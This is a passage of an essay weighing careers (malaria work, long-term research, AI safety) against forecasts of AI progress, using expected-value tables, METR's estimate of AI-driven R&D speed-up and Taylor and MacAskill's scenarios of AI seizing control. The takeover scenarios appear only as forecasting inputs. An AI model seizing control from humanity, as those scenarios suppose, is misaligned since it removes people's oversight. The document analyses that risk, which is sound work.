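The other dispute is about whether the panel's answers were probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A respondent who is almost certain that 70% will choose "moderate" and 30% "slow" should answer 70 and 30, even though she is almost certain that "moderate" will be the most common choice. An answer of 30% for slow progress therefore needn't mean a 30% chance that progress will be slow. The institute corrected its report and public summary after titotal and others pointed this out, as recorded in the comments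 on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Karger and colleagues required respondents' answers to add up to one and treat them as probabilities, but they also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose. If some respondents instead predicted how the panel's votes would split, the 61.4% is less reliable than it looks. The forecast of 3.5% growth doesn't have this problem, because respondents assumed that rapid progress had happened.

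Experts have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI on three earlier tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

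A commenter thought the programming result was less impressive than it sounds. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier systems had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. Even so, repeated errors in the same direction are a good reason to move the panel's dates for AGI earlier.

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, adds to that reason. It estimates a twofold speed-up relative to March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research, but calls that figure very uncertain.

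The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another year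 of progress but has little confidence in that conclusion.

All this evidence is about what AI can do, so it makes an early arrival more likely but hardly tests the economists' view that capable AI will change the economy slowly. A small hint on that question comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company's overall progress had only doubled. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If they are even roughly right, much of the gain for individuals did not carry through to the results of a company that was eager to use AI and very good at it, and even less would probably carry through at a rural health service.

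### Three illustrative sets of probabilities

The sets below turn these forecasts into probabilities for the five futures. They are illustrations, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them. In each set, powerful AI counts as early if it arrives by 2050. If it arrives later, the future is slow, and if it hasn't arrived by about the end of the forecaster's range, the future is non-transformative.

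| Future | Expert panel | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| Very good outcome | 4% | 27% | 12% |
| Muddled future | 34% | 28% | 6% |
| Slow future | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Non-transformative future | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| **Last three together** | **94%** | **63%** | **18%** |

**The expert panel.** The panel's answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a 40% chance that it arrives between then and 2100, and a 20% chance of none before 2100. Of the first 40 points, 5% (2 points) goes to catastrophe, based on the median expert's figure for 2050 if progress is rapid. The economists give a 10% chance of growth above 7% under rapid progress, and this set of estimates counts all such growth as a very good outcome. Of the remaining 38 points, about 4 therefore go to a very good outcome and 34 to a muddled future.

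**Ord.** Ord's median arrival date is 2038 and his 90th percentile is about 2126, so his chance of arrival by 2050 is between 50% and 90%. The set uses 65%, because 2050 is much closer to the median. Ord leaves a 10% chance of a wait of over a century, which the set counts as a non-transformative future. The other 25% goes to a slow one. The chance of catastrophe is the 1 in 10 from his book, placed entirely before 2050 for simplicity. The remaining 55 points are split almost evenly between the very good and muddled futures, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% chance of explosive growth. Treating all explosive growth as very good favours the dilemma, as does applying their figure for 2100 to the years before 2050.

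**Kokotajlo** gives a 70% chance of catastrophe on the present course and a little over 10% to arrival after 2050. The set rounds the second figure to 12% and divides it between the slow and non-transformative futures. It splits the remaining 18% so that a very good outcome is twice as likely as a muddled future. That ratio is purely an assumption, made in the dilemma's favour. He made his arrival forecast before the November update, so his chance of a slow future may now be lower.

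If we again assume that the malaria career does 100 units of good in each of the last three futures and none in the first two, its expected value is 94 units on the panel's figures, 63 on Ord's and 18 on Kokotajlo's. Only Kokotajlo's figures give a loss within the 50 to 90% range that a commenter suggested to Clatterbuck and arvomm. Premise 4 is plausible for someone who shares Kokotajlo's view of the danger, but false on the other two sets of figures.

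In the Ord set, the combined probability of the last three futures depends most on where the line is drawn between a very good outcome and a muddled future. It would rise from 63% to about 85% if only a tenth of the 55 points went to a very good outcome, as in the economists' figures, and fall to 35% if all of them did. Other changes matter less. Substituting only the panel's 40% chance of arrival by 2050 raises the total to 75%, and substituting only its 5% chance of catastrophe after an early arrival raises it to about 66%.

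In the Kokotajlo set, the total depends more on the chance of catastrophe than on the split between very good and muddled outcomes. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 10%, while keeping a very good outcome twice as likely as a muddled one, would raise the total from 18% to 38%. Moving all of the very good outcome's 12% to the muddled outcome would raise it only to 30%.

The definition of "transformative" can shift a lot of probability between the muddled and non-transformative futures without changing their total much. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will compare with the rise of humans. The chance of transformative AI is therefore 35% if only the last two count, and 70% if electricity counts too. But if AI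 matters as much as electricity did and malaria persists, the graduate's work remains useful whether she calls that future muddled or non-transformative.

Whether a future is muddled or very good also depends on the problem. If AI ends malaria by 2040 but factory farms keep growing, the future counts as very good for the malaria job but muddled for someone who campaigns for farm animals. So the campaigner should move some probability from the second row of the table to the third.

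## Should you act as if the future where your work matters most will happen?

Someone who accepts both halves of the dilemma can still defend the malaria job. She may reason that her work on malaria won't have mattered if AI kills everyone or cures every disease, so she should plan for the futures in which it will matter. Those futures have a combined chance of only 18% on the figures based on Kokotajlo's forecasts, but by this reasoning she can ignore that and act as if one of them is certain.

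For some choices, it is right to act as if the future where they matter most will happen. Suppose the graduate has to pick one of two pension funds with the same contributions. If AI kills everyone, neither fund pays out, and if AI makes everyone rich, she won't need the money. Her choice matters only if she grows old in a fairly ordinary economy, so she should pick the fund that does better there, even if she gives that future only a 5% chance.

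For any two options A and B,

EV(A) − EV(B) = Σ p(future) × (good A does there − good B does there)

If options A and B do equally well in some future, the probability of that future doesn't affect which option is better. If they differ in only one future, the option that does better there is better overall, however improbable that future is. This holds even if both options do good in the other futures. For example, if two malaria jobs would each save 200 children before a catastrophe, someone choosing between them can ignore the futures where the catastrophe happens.

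A low probability still limits how much the choice matters. If the better fund would pay her $20,000 more in a future that has a 5% chance of happening, picking it is worth $1,000 to her on average, so she shouldn't pay an adviser $2,000 to find out which fund it is.

Someone deciding whether to save for a pension shouldn't just act as if she will have an ordinary old age, because money she spends now is useful to her in every future. Suppose a dollar saved is worth three times as much to her as a dollar spent now if she has an ordinary old age, and nothing otherwise. Saving is then better only if the chance of an ordinary old age is above about 33%. If she acts as if it will happen, she will save even if the chance is only 5%. Choosing a career is usually like this too, because the choice makes a difference in several futures, not just one.

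### A slow career and a quick one

The table compares a career in long-term research with one that produces results within a few years. All the numbers are invented, and the table treats slow futures as non-transformative to simplify the arithmetic.

| Future | Lives saved, long-payoff career | Lives saved, quick-payoff career | Milder probabilities | Harsher probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
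| Catastrophe | 50 | 300 | 10% | 20% |
| Very good outcome | 100 | 300 | 30% | 60% |
| Muddled future | 600 | 300 | 35% | 15% |
| Non-transformative future | 1,000 | 300 | 25% | 5% |

With the milder probabilities, the long-payoff career saves

0.10 × 50 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.35 × 600 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 495 lives

on average, against 300 for the quick one. About 93% of the 495 comes from the last two futures. If the graduate had simply assumed that AI would fizzle out, she would have compared 1,000 lives with 300 and made the same choice.

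With the harsher probabilities, the long-payoff career saves only 210 lives on average, so the quick one is better. But someone who assumes that AI will fizzle out still compares 1,000 lives with 300 and chooses the long-payoff career, which saves 90 fewer on average than the quick one.

She wrongly assumes that the two careers are equally valuable in the first two futures. A catastrophe or a very good outcome would remove most of the value of the research, but by then she would already have saved 300 people in the quick career. So Premises 1 and 2 can be nearly true of one career and false of the other.

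On the three illustrative sets of probabilities, the long-payoff career saves an average of 809 lives with the expert panel's figures, 550 with Ord's and 203 with Kokotajlo's. The graduate therefore can't choose a career without deciding what she thinks will happen. She should take the long-payoff career if she trusts the panel or Ord, and the quick-payoff one if she trusts Kokotajlo.

### Playing to your outs

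People who work on AI safety call planning around an unlikely success "playing to your outs." *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) borrows the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly may have only a few cards left in her deck, called outs, that would still let her win. If she tries to limit the damage, she will almost certainly lose, so she should work out which cards could save her and play so that she can win if she draws one.

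Suppose a card player has 40 cards left in her deck, and two of them could win her the game. She has a 5% chance of drawing one next turn. A cautious play loses whatever she draws, while a bold play wins if she draws one of the two, so she should play boldly. This reasoning works because a narrow defeat is no better for her than a crushing one. For someone working on malaria, however, some bad futures are better than others. A catastrophe in 2046 is less bad if 300 people have already lived twenty years longer because of that work.

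Ladish was writing for people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, and their position is closer to the card player's. He was replying to an essay Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, and he took most of it seriously despite the date. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely to lose. He warned against acting as if a clever scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it can't.

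One of his reasons is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume it away too, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of existing. He thought that even if the argument were sound, a person could use it only once.

The graduate could easily do this with a vaccine project. She assumes that AI progress will stall, which she thinks is 20% likely. She also assumes that her funder will keep paying for twenty years, which she thinks is 50% likely if AI stalls, and that no rival will finish first, which she thinks is 50% likely if both of the other assumptions hold. Her plan now depends on three assumptions that have a 5% chance of all being true, so a project that would save 1,000 lives if they were true would save an average of 50.

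Yudkowsky also expected that if humanity survives, it will be because of luck that nobody planned for. The people able to use that luck will be those who kept an accurate picture of their situation and still have resources left. Someone who has committed everything to one imagined stroke of luck will struggle to use a different one.

Ladish agrees that nobody should assume their favorite plan will work, but he thinks people may work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts look doubtful. Suppose avoiding extinction takes both a technical method and a treaty, and the treaty has a 20% chance of being agreed. Raising the chance of the technical method by one percentage point then raises the chance of survival by 0.2 points. A researcher who values her work this way has already discounted it by 80% because the treaty may not happen, so she isn't assuming that it will.

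Readers of Ladish's post objected that nobody can count humanity's outs the way a Magic player can count hers. A person who plays to the outs she has thought of may ruin others she never noticed. One reader pointed out that things may turn out less bad than a losing player fears, in which case ordinary sensible play beats a gamble on one card. Another doubted that the idea would work for a large group, because a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often get in one another's way. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things an out might require.

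A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, found the idea useful but also complained that people overuse it. The participant said that people who take it too far tell themselves that alignment may turn out easier than they feared, or that all they need to do is beat China. The participant wanted pessimists to describe what success would look like, because that could still show which work was worth doing.

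*FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) uses the idea to defend work on reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, even though the benefits would come very slowly. The writer hopes that reprogenetics will produce people clever enough to find a way to survive AGI, but admits that it will be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

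But the writer's arithmetic doesn't assume that AGI will come late. It gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year and supposes that humanity would find a lasting solution in year 40 instead of year 50. If AGI would otherwise cause extinction, the earlier solution saves the world whenever AGI arrives between those dates:

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5%

With a 10% yearly chance, the gain is about 1%. Both calculations account for early AGI, which arrives within 15 years 79% of the time in this one and 54% in the other. The weaker assumption is that cleverer people would solve the problem. If they have a 1% chance of solving it, the 5% gain shrinks to 0.05%. That might still be a large benefit, but it depends far more on whether reprogenetics would work than on when AGI arrives.

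### Weighing futures instead of assuming one

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a LessWrong post, gives a procedure for people who are unsure when AGI will arrive. ("Argmax" means the option that scores highest.) The reader estimates the probability of AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, she writes the plan she would follow if she were sure of it and estimates how much that plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. She then multiplies each plan's effect by the probability of its date and works towards the plan with the highest product.

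This procedure is better than assuming a date, but it leaves out what each plan would do if AGI came at another time. Suppose a researcher gives early AGI a 40% chance and late AGI 60%. Starting work now would do 10 units of good if AGI came early and 8 if it came late. A doctorate would do nothing if AGI came early and 12 units if it came late. The procedure gives 4 for starting now and 7.2 for the doctorate. Counting both dates raises the value of starting now to 8.8 and leaves the doctorate at 7.2.

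A first-year university student who wrote about this kind of choice in 2026 did count every combination. The student compared a sprint into AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations and help the field grow, and gave short and medium timelines equal chances:

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Build foundations | 0 | 50 | 25 |

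On these invented numbers, the sprint is the better choice only if short timelines are more than about 91% likely. The student concluded that people should bet on the future where they have the most leverage instead of the most likely one, but the arithmetic doesn't support that as a general rule. At 95% confidence in short timelines, the student would still have far more leverage in medium timelines, but the sprint would be the better choice, by 4.85 to 2.5.

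The 91% also depends heavily on the 50 units assigned to building foundations. If that figure were 20, and the sprint did 20 units of good under short timelines instead of 5, the sprint would do more good at even odds, with 11 expected units to 10. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* examines which timelines give people more influence.

The plan with the highest expected impact can still be hard to follow. One reader of the LessWrong post imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact under long timelines but thinks short ones are seven times as likely. Planning for long timelines gives her slightly more expected impact. But she would then spend years preparing for a future she thinks has a 12.5% chance of happening, and the reader thought the strain might make her less effective. If it reduced her impact by more than an eighth, planning for short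 timelines would have been better.

Another reader noticed that someone who is certain when something will happen has no use for evidence about the timing. A graduate who assumes AI will stall has no reason to check whether it has, or to prefer a job she could leave if it hasn't.

### Work that changes which future happens

Malaria work and vaccine research do good within whichever future arrives, and the sums so far have held the probabilities of those futures fixed. People do AI safety work mainly to change the probabilities, so its value takes a different form:

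value of safety work = Σ (change in p(future)) × (value of that future)

If the graduate assumes that AI will fizzle out, she sets the chance of catastrophe at zero. No career can then change that chance, so AI safety work looks worthless, however much good it would really do. The same happens if she assumes that catastrophe is certain. To compare safety work with anything else, she has to allow that more than one future is possible.

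Suppose the safety job would slightly reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, it matches the long-payoff career's 495 lives when

reduction in extinction risk × 8,000,000,000 = 495

which gives a reduction of about 1 in 16 million. In years of life, the safety job needs to do somewhat better. A child who survives malaria may live another 60 years, while Bostrom's figure for the average person alive today is 40, so the safety job breaks even at about 1 in 11 million.

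### Can one person reduce the risk by that much?

The graduate can make a rough estimate from what the whole field might achieve. Assume that each doubling of the number of people working on AI safety cuts extinction risk by the same amount, D. The newest member of a field of N people then cuts it by about

D / (0.69 × N)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 5,000 people in the field, which fits 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand, one more person has these effects:

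| Doubling the field cuts extinction risk by | One more person cuts it by about | Present lives saved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 350,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1 in 35 million | 230 |

The long-payoff career is the better choice only if doubling the field would cut the risk by less than about 0.02 percentage points. Whether that is plausible depends on how large the risk is. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. If all of that is extinction, doubling the field would have to remove only about a thousandth of the risk to reach that threshold. With the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%, it would have to remove almost a fifth. Someone who agrees with the sceptics can reasonably doubt that another 5,000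 people would achieve that.

The size of a field also affects how much one more person adds to it. One reader of the LessWrong post thought a researcher would be more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. By the formula, she would be five times as useful. The *FAQ* makes the same point by asking whether its reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification. If AI safety grew to 100,000 people, the next recruit would beat the long-payoff career only if doubling the field cut extinction risk by more than 0.4 points.

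These figures are also for a typical recruit who adds to the number of people doing the work. If the number of posts is fixed and the graduate is only 5% better than the next applicant, she contributes 5% of what the post achieves. In the middle row of the table, that is 115 lives, well below the 495 from the malaria post. The 495 already allows for whoever would otherwise have taken that post. The graduate's total is higher than 115 if the person she displaces does something else useful.

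### The risk of making things worse

Safety work can also raise the risk it is meant to lower. A method that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them easier to sell, and companies may build more powerful ones sooner. A campaign may provoke a company or government into resisting all regulation. In the discussion of Ladish's post, one reader argued that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to come up with than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could undo the work of many careful ones.

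Small doubts about the direction of the effect can change which career is better. Suppose the graduate's work will change extinction risk by 1 in a million, with a 55% chance of lowering it and a 45% chance of raising it. On average, this lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, which is worth 800 lives. If the chances are 52% and 48%, the average reduction is 1 in 25 million, worth 320 lives, and the long-payoff career is better. Few people could tell 55% from 52% here. If she has no idea which way her work would push the risk, this calculation gives her no reason to prefer the safety job.

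Whether her work lowers the risk by delaying superintelligence also matters. Counting only people alive now, Bostrom argues that it is often better to accept even a high chance of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner, since most of these people will otherwise die of old age or disease. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year delay has to cut extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to prevent more deaths among people alive now than it allows.

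A graduate who campaigns for a long pause therefore can't simply multiply the reduction in risk by eight billion. In many cases, Bostrom prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before releasing it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who makes AI safer without delaying it doesn't have to account for harm from delay.

### Future generations and very small probabilities

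Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If eight billion people lived in each 80-year lifetime for the next million years, that would be another 100 trillion lives. If we count all those lives, the safety job would need to cut extinction risk by about 1 in 200 billion to match the long-payoff career.

Ethicists disagree about whether to count them. On some views, a person never coming into existence is no loss to anyone, so the total stays at eight billion. On others, a happy life that never happens is as great a loss as one that ends early. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on the larger number, because the effect of one more recruit exceeds the 1 in 16 million threshold in two of the three rows above.

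If the graduate counts distant effects for one job, she must count them for the other, including the descendants and better institutions that may follow from saving children. With a threshold of 1 in 200 billion, even a tiny effect of malaria work on extinction risk could change the answer. Nobody knows how large these effects are, or whether they are all good. Counting future generations therefore makes the stakes much larger but the comparison less reliable.

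Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger offers to save trillions of lives in return for your wallet. You are almost sure he is lying, but however unlikely you think his story is, he can promise enough lives that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who always maximises expected value is therefore easy to exploit.

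A chance of 1 in 16 million needn't be like the mugger's offer. If 5,000 people together cut extinction risk by one percentage point, each contributes on average a cut of 1 in 500,000. Each person's share is small because many people do the work, but the joint project has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Voters in a large election are in a similar position. The comparison with the mugger is fairer if the whole field has almost no chance of helping, because then the only reason to do the work is the size of the stakes.

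Errors in the estimate are a more practical worry. Suppose the graduate calculates that she would cut the risk by 1 in a million, but there is only a 1 in 20 chance that her reasoning is sound. If she would otherwise have no effect, the average reduction is 1 in 20 million, which is worth 400 lives, fewer than the long-payoff career saves. People who compare many speculative projects are also likely to choose one whose value they have overestimated, because an overestimate makes a project look better. The malaria figures can be wrong too, but researchers can correct them by counting deaths.

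She may also prefer to be fairly sure of helping someone. If she takes the safety job, she will almost certainly not be the person who prevents extinction. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests that readers who dislike this kind of risk choose a plan that does some good under each of their timelines. That makes sense for someone who wants her own work to succeed. But it doesn't matter to the people she might help whose work saves them, and a large group of people who each take a good gamble will do more on average than a group who each choose the safer option.

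### Does AI work outweigh everything else?

The commenter who disagreed with Clatterbuck over the undercutting argument thought that AI work almost always outweighs other work. The break-even figures mostly support the commenter's way of framing the question. If AI had no effect on the long-payoff career, that career would save 1,000 lives, as in the non-transformative future, and safety work would match it by cutting extinction risk by 1 in 8 million. Accounting for AI's possible effects lowers the career's value to 495 lives, so safety work would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 16 million. Undercutting therefore halves the reduction needed, while reasonable estimates of what one safety researcher achieves differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

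Uncertainty this large is also a reason to be careful with the conclusion that other work is "almost always" outweighed, because it includes many cases in which the malaria job is better. It is the better choice if the sceptics are right about the danger, if the graduate would displace an equally good applicant for the safety job, or if her safety work is nearly as likely to do harm as good. But the safety job is probably worth several times as much for someone who has a talent for the research, thinks extinction is at least a few per cent likely, and has good reason to think her work would help.

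These calculations can also favour work outside AI. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons, one of Clatterbuck's examples, may reduce the risk of extinction too, so the same eight billion lives count in their favour. The sharper contrast is between careers that change the likelihood of extinction and those that do good in whatever future arrives.

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach* describes the organisation's move to AI as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. 80,000 Hours thinks the bet is right in expectation, and recognises that people with different timelines or a lower estimate of the risk may disagree. An organisation can make such a bet while admitting that the outcome is uncertain, and can drop it if the odds change.

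Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay worried that people who ask only whether AI makes their work useless will find a reason to keep doing nearly the same work. The commenter thought they should ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere, and would be surprised if the most important problems were nearly the same under short timelines as under long ones. The authors replied that they didn't want to replace one mistake with its opposite, and called for more careful evaluation of projects inside and outside AI.

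## Do longer timelines give people more influence?

With the invented figures, the long-payoff career saves twenty times as many people if AI fizzles out as it does in a catastrophe. Several writers have estimated how leverage depends on timelines, but only for work on AI. The graduate can apply their estimates to malaria only where the reasons behind them also hold for malaria.

### AI work in 2027, 2035 and 2045

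*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, describes three scenarios in which AI takes over all research on improving AI by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops this AI. Governments have barely begun to use AI, no treaty limits it, and it then improves very fast. In the 2035 scenario, people have had almost a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, most of the economy uses AI, and progress from then on is probably slower.

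Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of helping. Someone can make it less likely that AI systems seize control from humanity, or she can make the future better if they don't:

value of preventing takeover = (cut in the chance of takeover) × (value of a future without takeover)

value of improving the future = (increase in the value of a future without takeover) × (chance of avoiding takeover)

People who argue about timelines usually discuss only how much risk they could remove. Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth less if the world that survives is likely to go badly for other reasons. To estimate how good that world would be, they assume that nearly all the possible value lies in a future close to the best one, and they ask how likely such a future is. Each percentage below assumes that the world has avoided a takeover and everything in the rows above:

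| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
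| **Product, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control almost all the world's resources. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over every other country, and a 22% chance that such a lead ends in a coup. She gives China a 10% chance of the lead and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it gets it. The total risk is

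0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 24%

which leaves the 76% in the first row. By 2045 she puts the risk of an American coup at only 7%, but China's chance of the lead has risen to 50%, which cancels the improvement.

The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered diseases. They become slightly more likely the longer the world has dangerous AI but lacks the defences that superintelligence might build.

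The third row depends on whether enough powerful people start with values that would lead them, after careful thought, to a near-best future. MacAskill is much more pessimistic about this than Taylor. He takes seriously the view that such values require some sympathy for utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good they do. The fourth row covers the ways even people with good values might fail. They might lock those values in too early, fall for a persuasive ideology that AI has produced, or fail to strike bargains with people who want something else.

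MacAskill's products are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, but both authors rate 2035 highest, and only the ratios affect which date to work towards. Suppose someone could cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. By Taylor's figures, she would have to cut it by 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good, and by 1.93 points in the 2045 one. By MacAskill's, she would need 1.54 and 1.58 points. (Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. That would reduce her 1.93 to about 1.75 without changing the order.)

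The two find it plausible that researchers and policy staff who already know the field could remove that much more risk in the 2027 scenario, because the danger is greater on short timelines, few other people will have started work, and skilled staff will be scarcer than money. Funders, by contrast, cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects within a year or two. If they have until 2035, they can build organisations gradually. They may also be able to hire AI workers in large numbers if AI improves slowly after it reaches human level.

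People who want to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over should look further ahead, to around 2045. Taylor and MacAskill expect longer timelines to make takeover less likely, because safety research will have advanced and slower progress gives people time to react. But they acknowledge that today's systems learn from human writing and may be safer than whatever replaces them. They are also unsure whether longer timelines make the future easier to improve. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but today's AI safety researchers would probably have less influence over the leading projects, especially if those were in China.

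The authors trust their method more than their numbers. Until they took China's growing influence into account, they had expected longer timelines to come out best, because short ones look so chaotic. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first.

The factors also match Taylor and MacAskill's explanation only loosely. They name the concentration of power as the main drawback of short timelines, but moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the first row by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill, compared with 10 to 22% for the third and fourth rows. Taylor describes her numbers for those two rows as guesses whose basis she can't explain, and MacAskill is especially unsure of the fourth. The third row may include some of the danger from concentrated power, since a hundred rulers would pass the first row's test and still leave out most people's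 values.

### When the important decisions happen

Trevor Levin puts much more weight on the next few years. In *Timelines to what?*, published in 2026 in Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, he argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Many of those decisions will come after AI becomes powerful, when people choose what to do with it.

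His example is a policy worker who is considering a master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036, after which employers would care more about the rest of her record. If she plans around transformative AI arriving at the end of 2033, she can work seven years without the degree or five years with it. The two choices are equal, since 5 × 1.4 = 7.

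Levin replaces the single date with four periods and gives each a percentage share of all the important decisions, using shares that Ryan Greenblatt roughly endorsed in conversation. On these shares, the policy worker loses 15 points by studying through the first period. The degree then adds 40% to the value of her next two periods, which are worth 45 points together. That gain of 18 points is larger than her loss, so she should enrol.

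Then Levin allows for leverage. He thinks that work before 2029 counts for three times as much as work in the following eight years, because few people are doing it and they already know which companies, techniques and politicians matter. After 2036 he expects many more people to be working on the problem, and he cuts the value of one person's work to a third:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share × leverage | Final weight |
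|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Dividing each product by their total, 103.3, gives the final weights. The policy worker would now lose about 44 points by doing the degree and gain only about 17, so they should take a job at once.

The result depends on the multiplier of 3. Because 15 × 1.2 = 18, the degree is the better choice if early work has less than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the next two periods. Levin took his multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He admits that they may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. He is on leave from his own master's and will probably not go back, but he doesn't conclude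 that nobody should take one. Even with a multiplier of 3, a degree that doubled someone's effectiveness would break even.

Levin and Forethought both advise people who can already do useful AI safety work to focus on short timelines. The Forethought note is less useful to someone who needs several years of training first, because its advice for direct workers assumes they can start today.

### Projects that take years

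Ord worries that people who work on AI may already be giving the next few years too much weight. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he lists projects that do little good in their first three years but may do a great deal later, such as founding a research field, building a movement or rising through a government department. He once decided there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*. But a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book would therefore lose 20% of its expected value, which now seems small to him.

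A slow project that loses a share r of its value in this way is still better than a quick one if it was originally more than 1 / (1 − r) times as good. This threshold is 1.25 times as good for a loss of 20% and twice as good for 50%. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, Ord thinks a five-year project might lose 20 to 50% of its value, and that this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

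Few people can choose between options that far apart. Ord's own, more modest guess is that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He wants people to specialise, with some working on the next year or two and others on the next twenty, so that they don't all bet on the same timeline.

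Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. He also expects people to choose better when they plan for a concrete situation that resembles the present. The objection he finds most persuasive is that a large part of the work should go into making the future better, and that people may have more influence over this if timelines are longer. He doesn't currently agree, but he is very uncertain.

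Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the arguments on both sides. Besides neglect and predictability, it gives two reasons to plan for early AI. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely may believe that most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines, and people who plan for early AI have time to change course if it doesn't come.

On the other hand, people who are now junior will have more influence later, and some work, such as negotiating an international agreement, may take many steps that must happen in sequence. A later American government may be more willing to regulate AI than Trump's is. Pessimists may think humanity is most likely to survive if AI comes late. The very best futures may also need long preparation, though the delay could let authoritarian governments take the lead.

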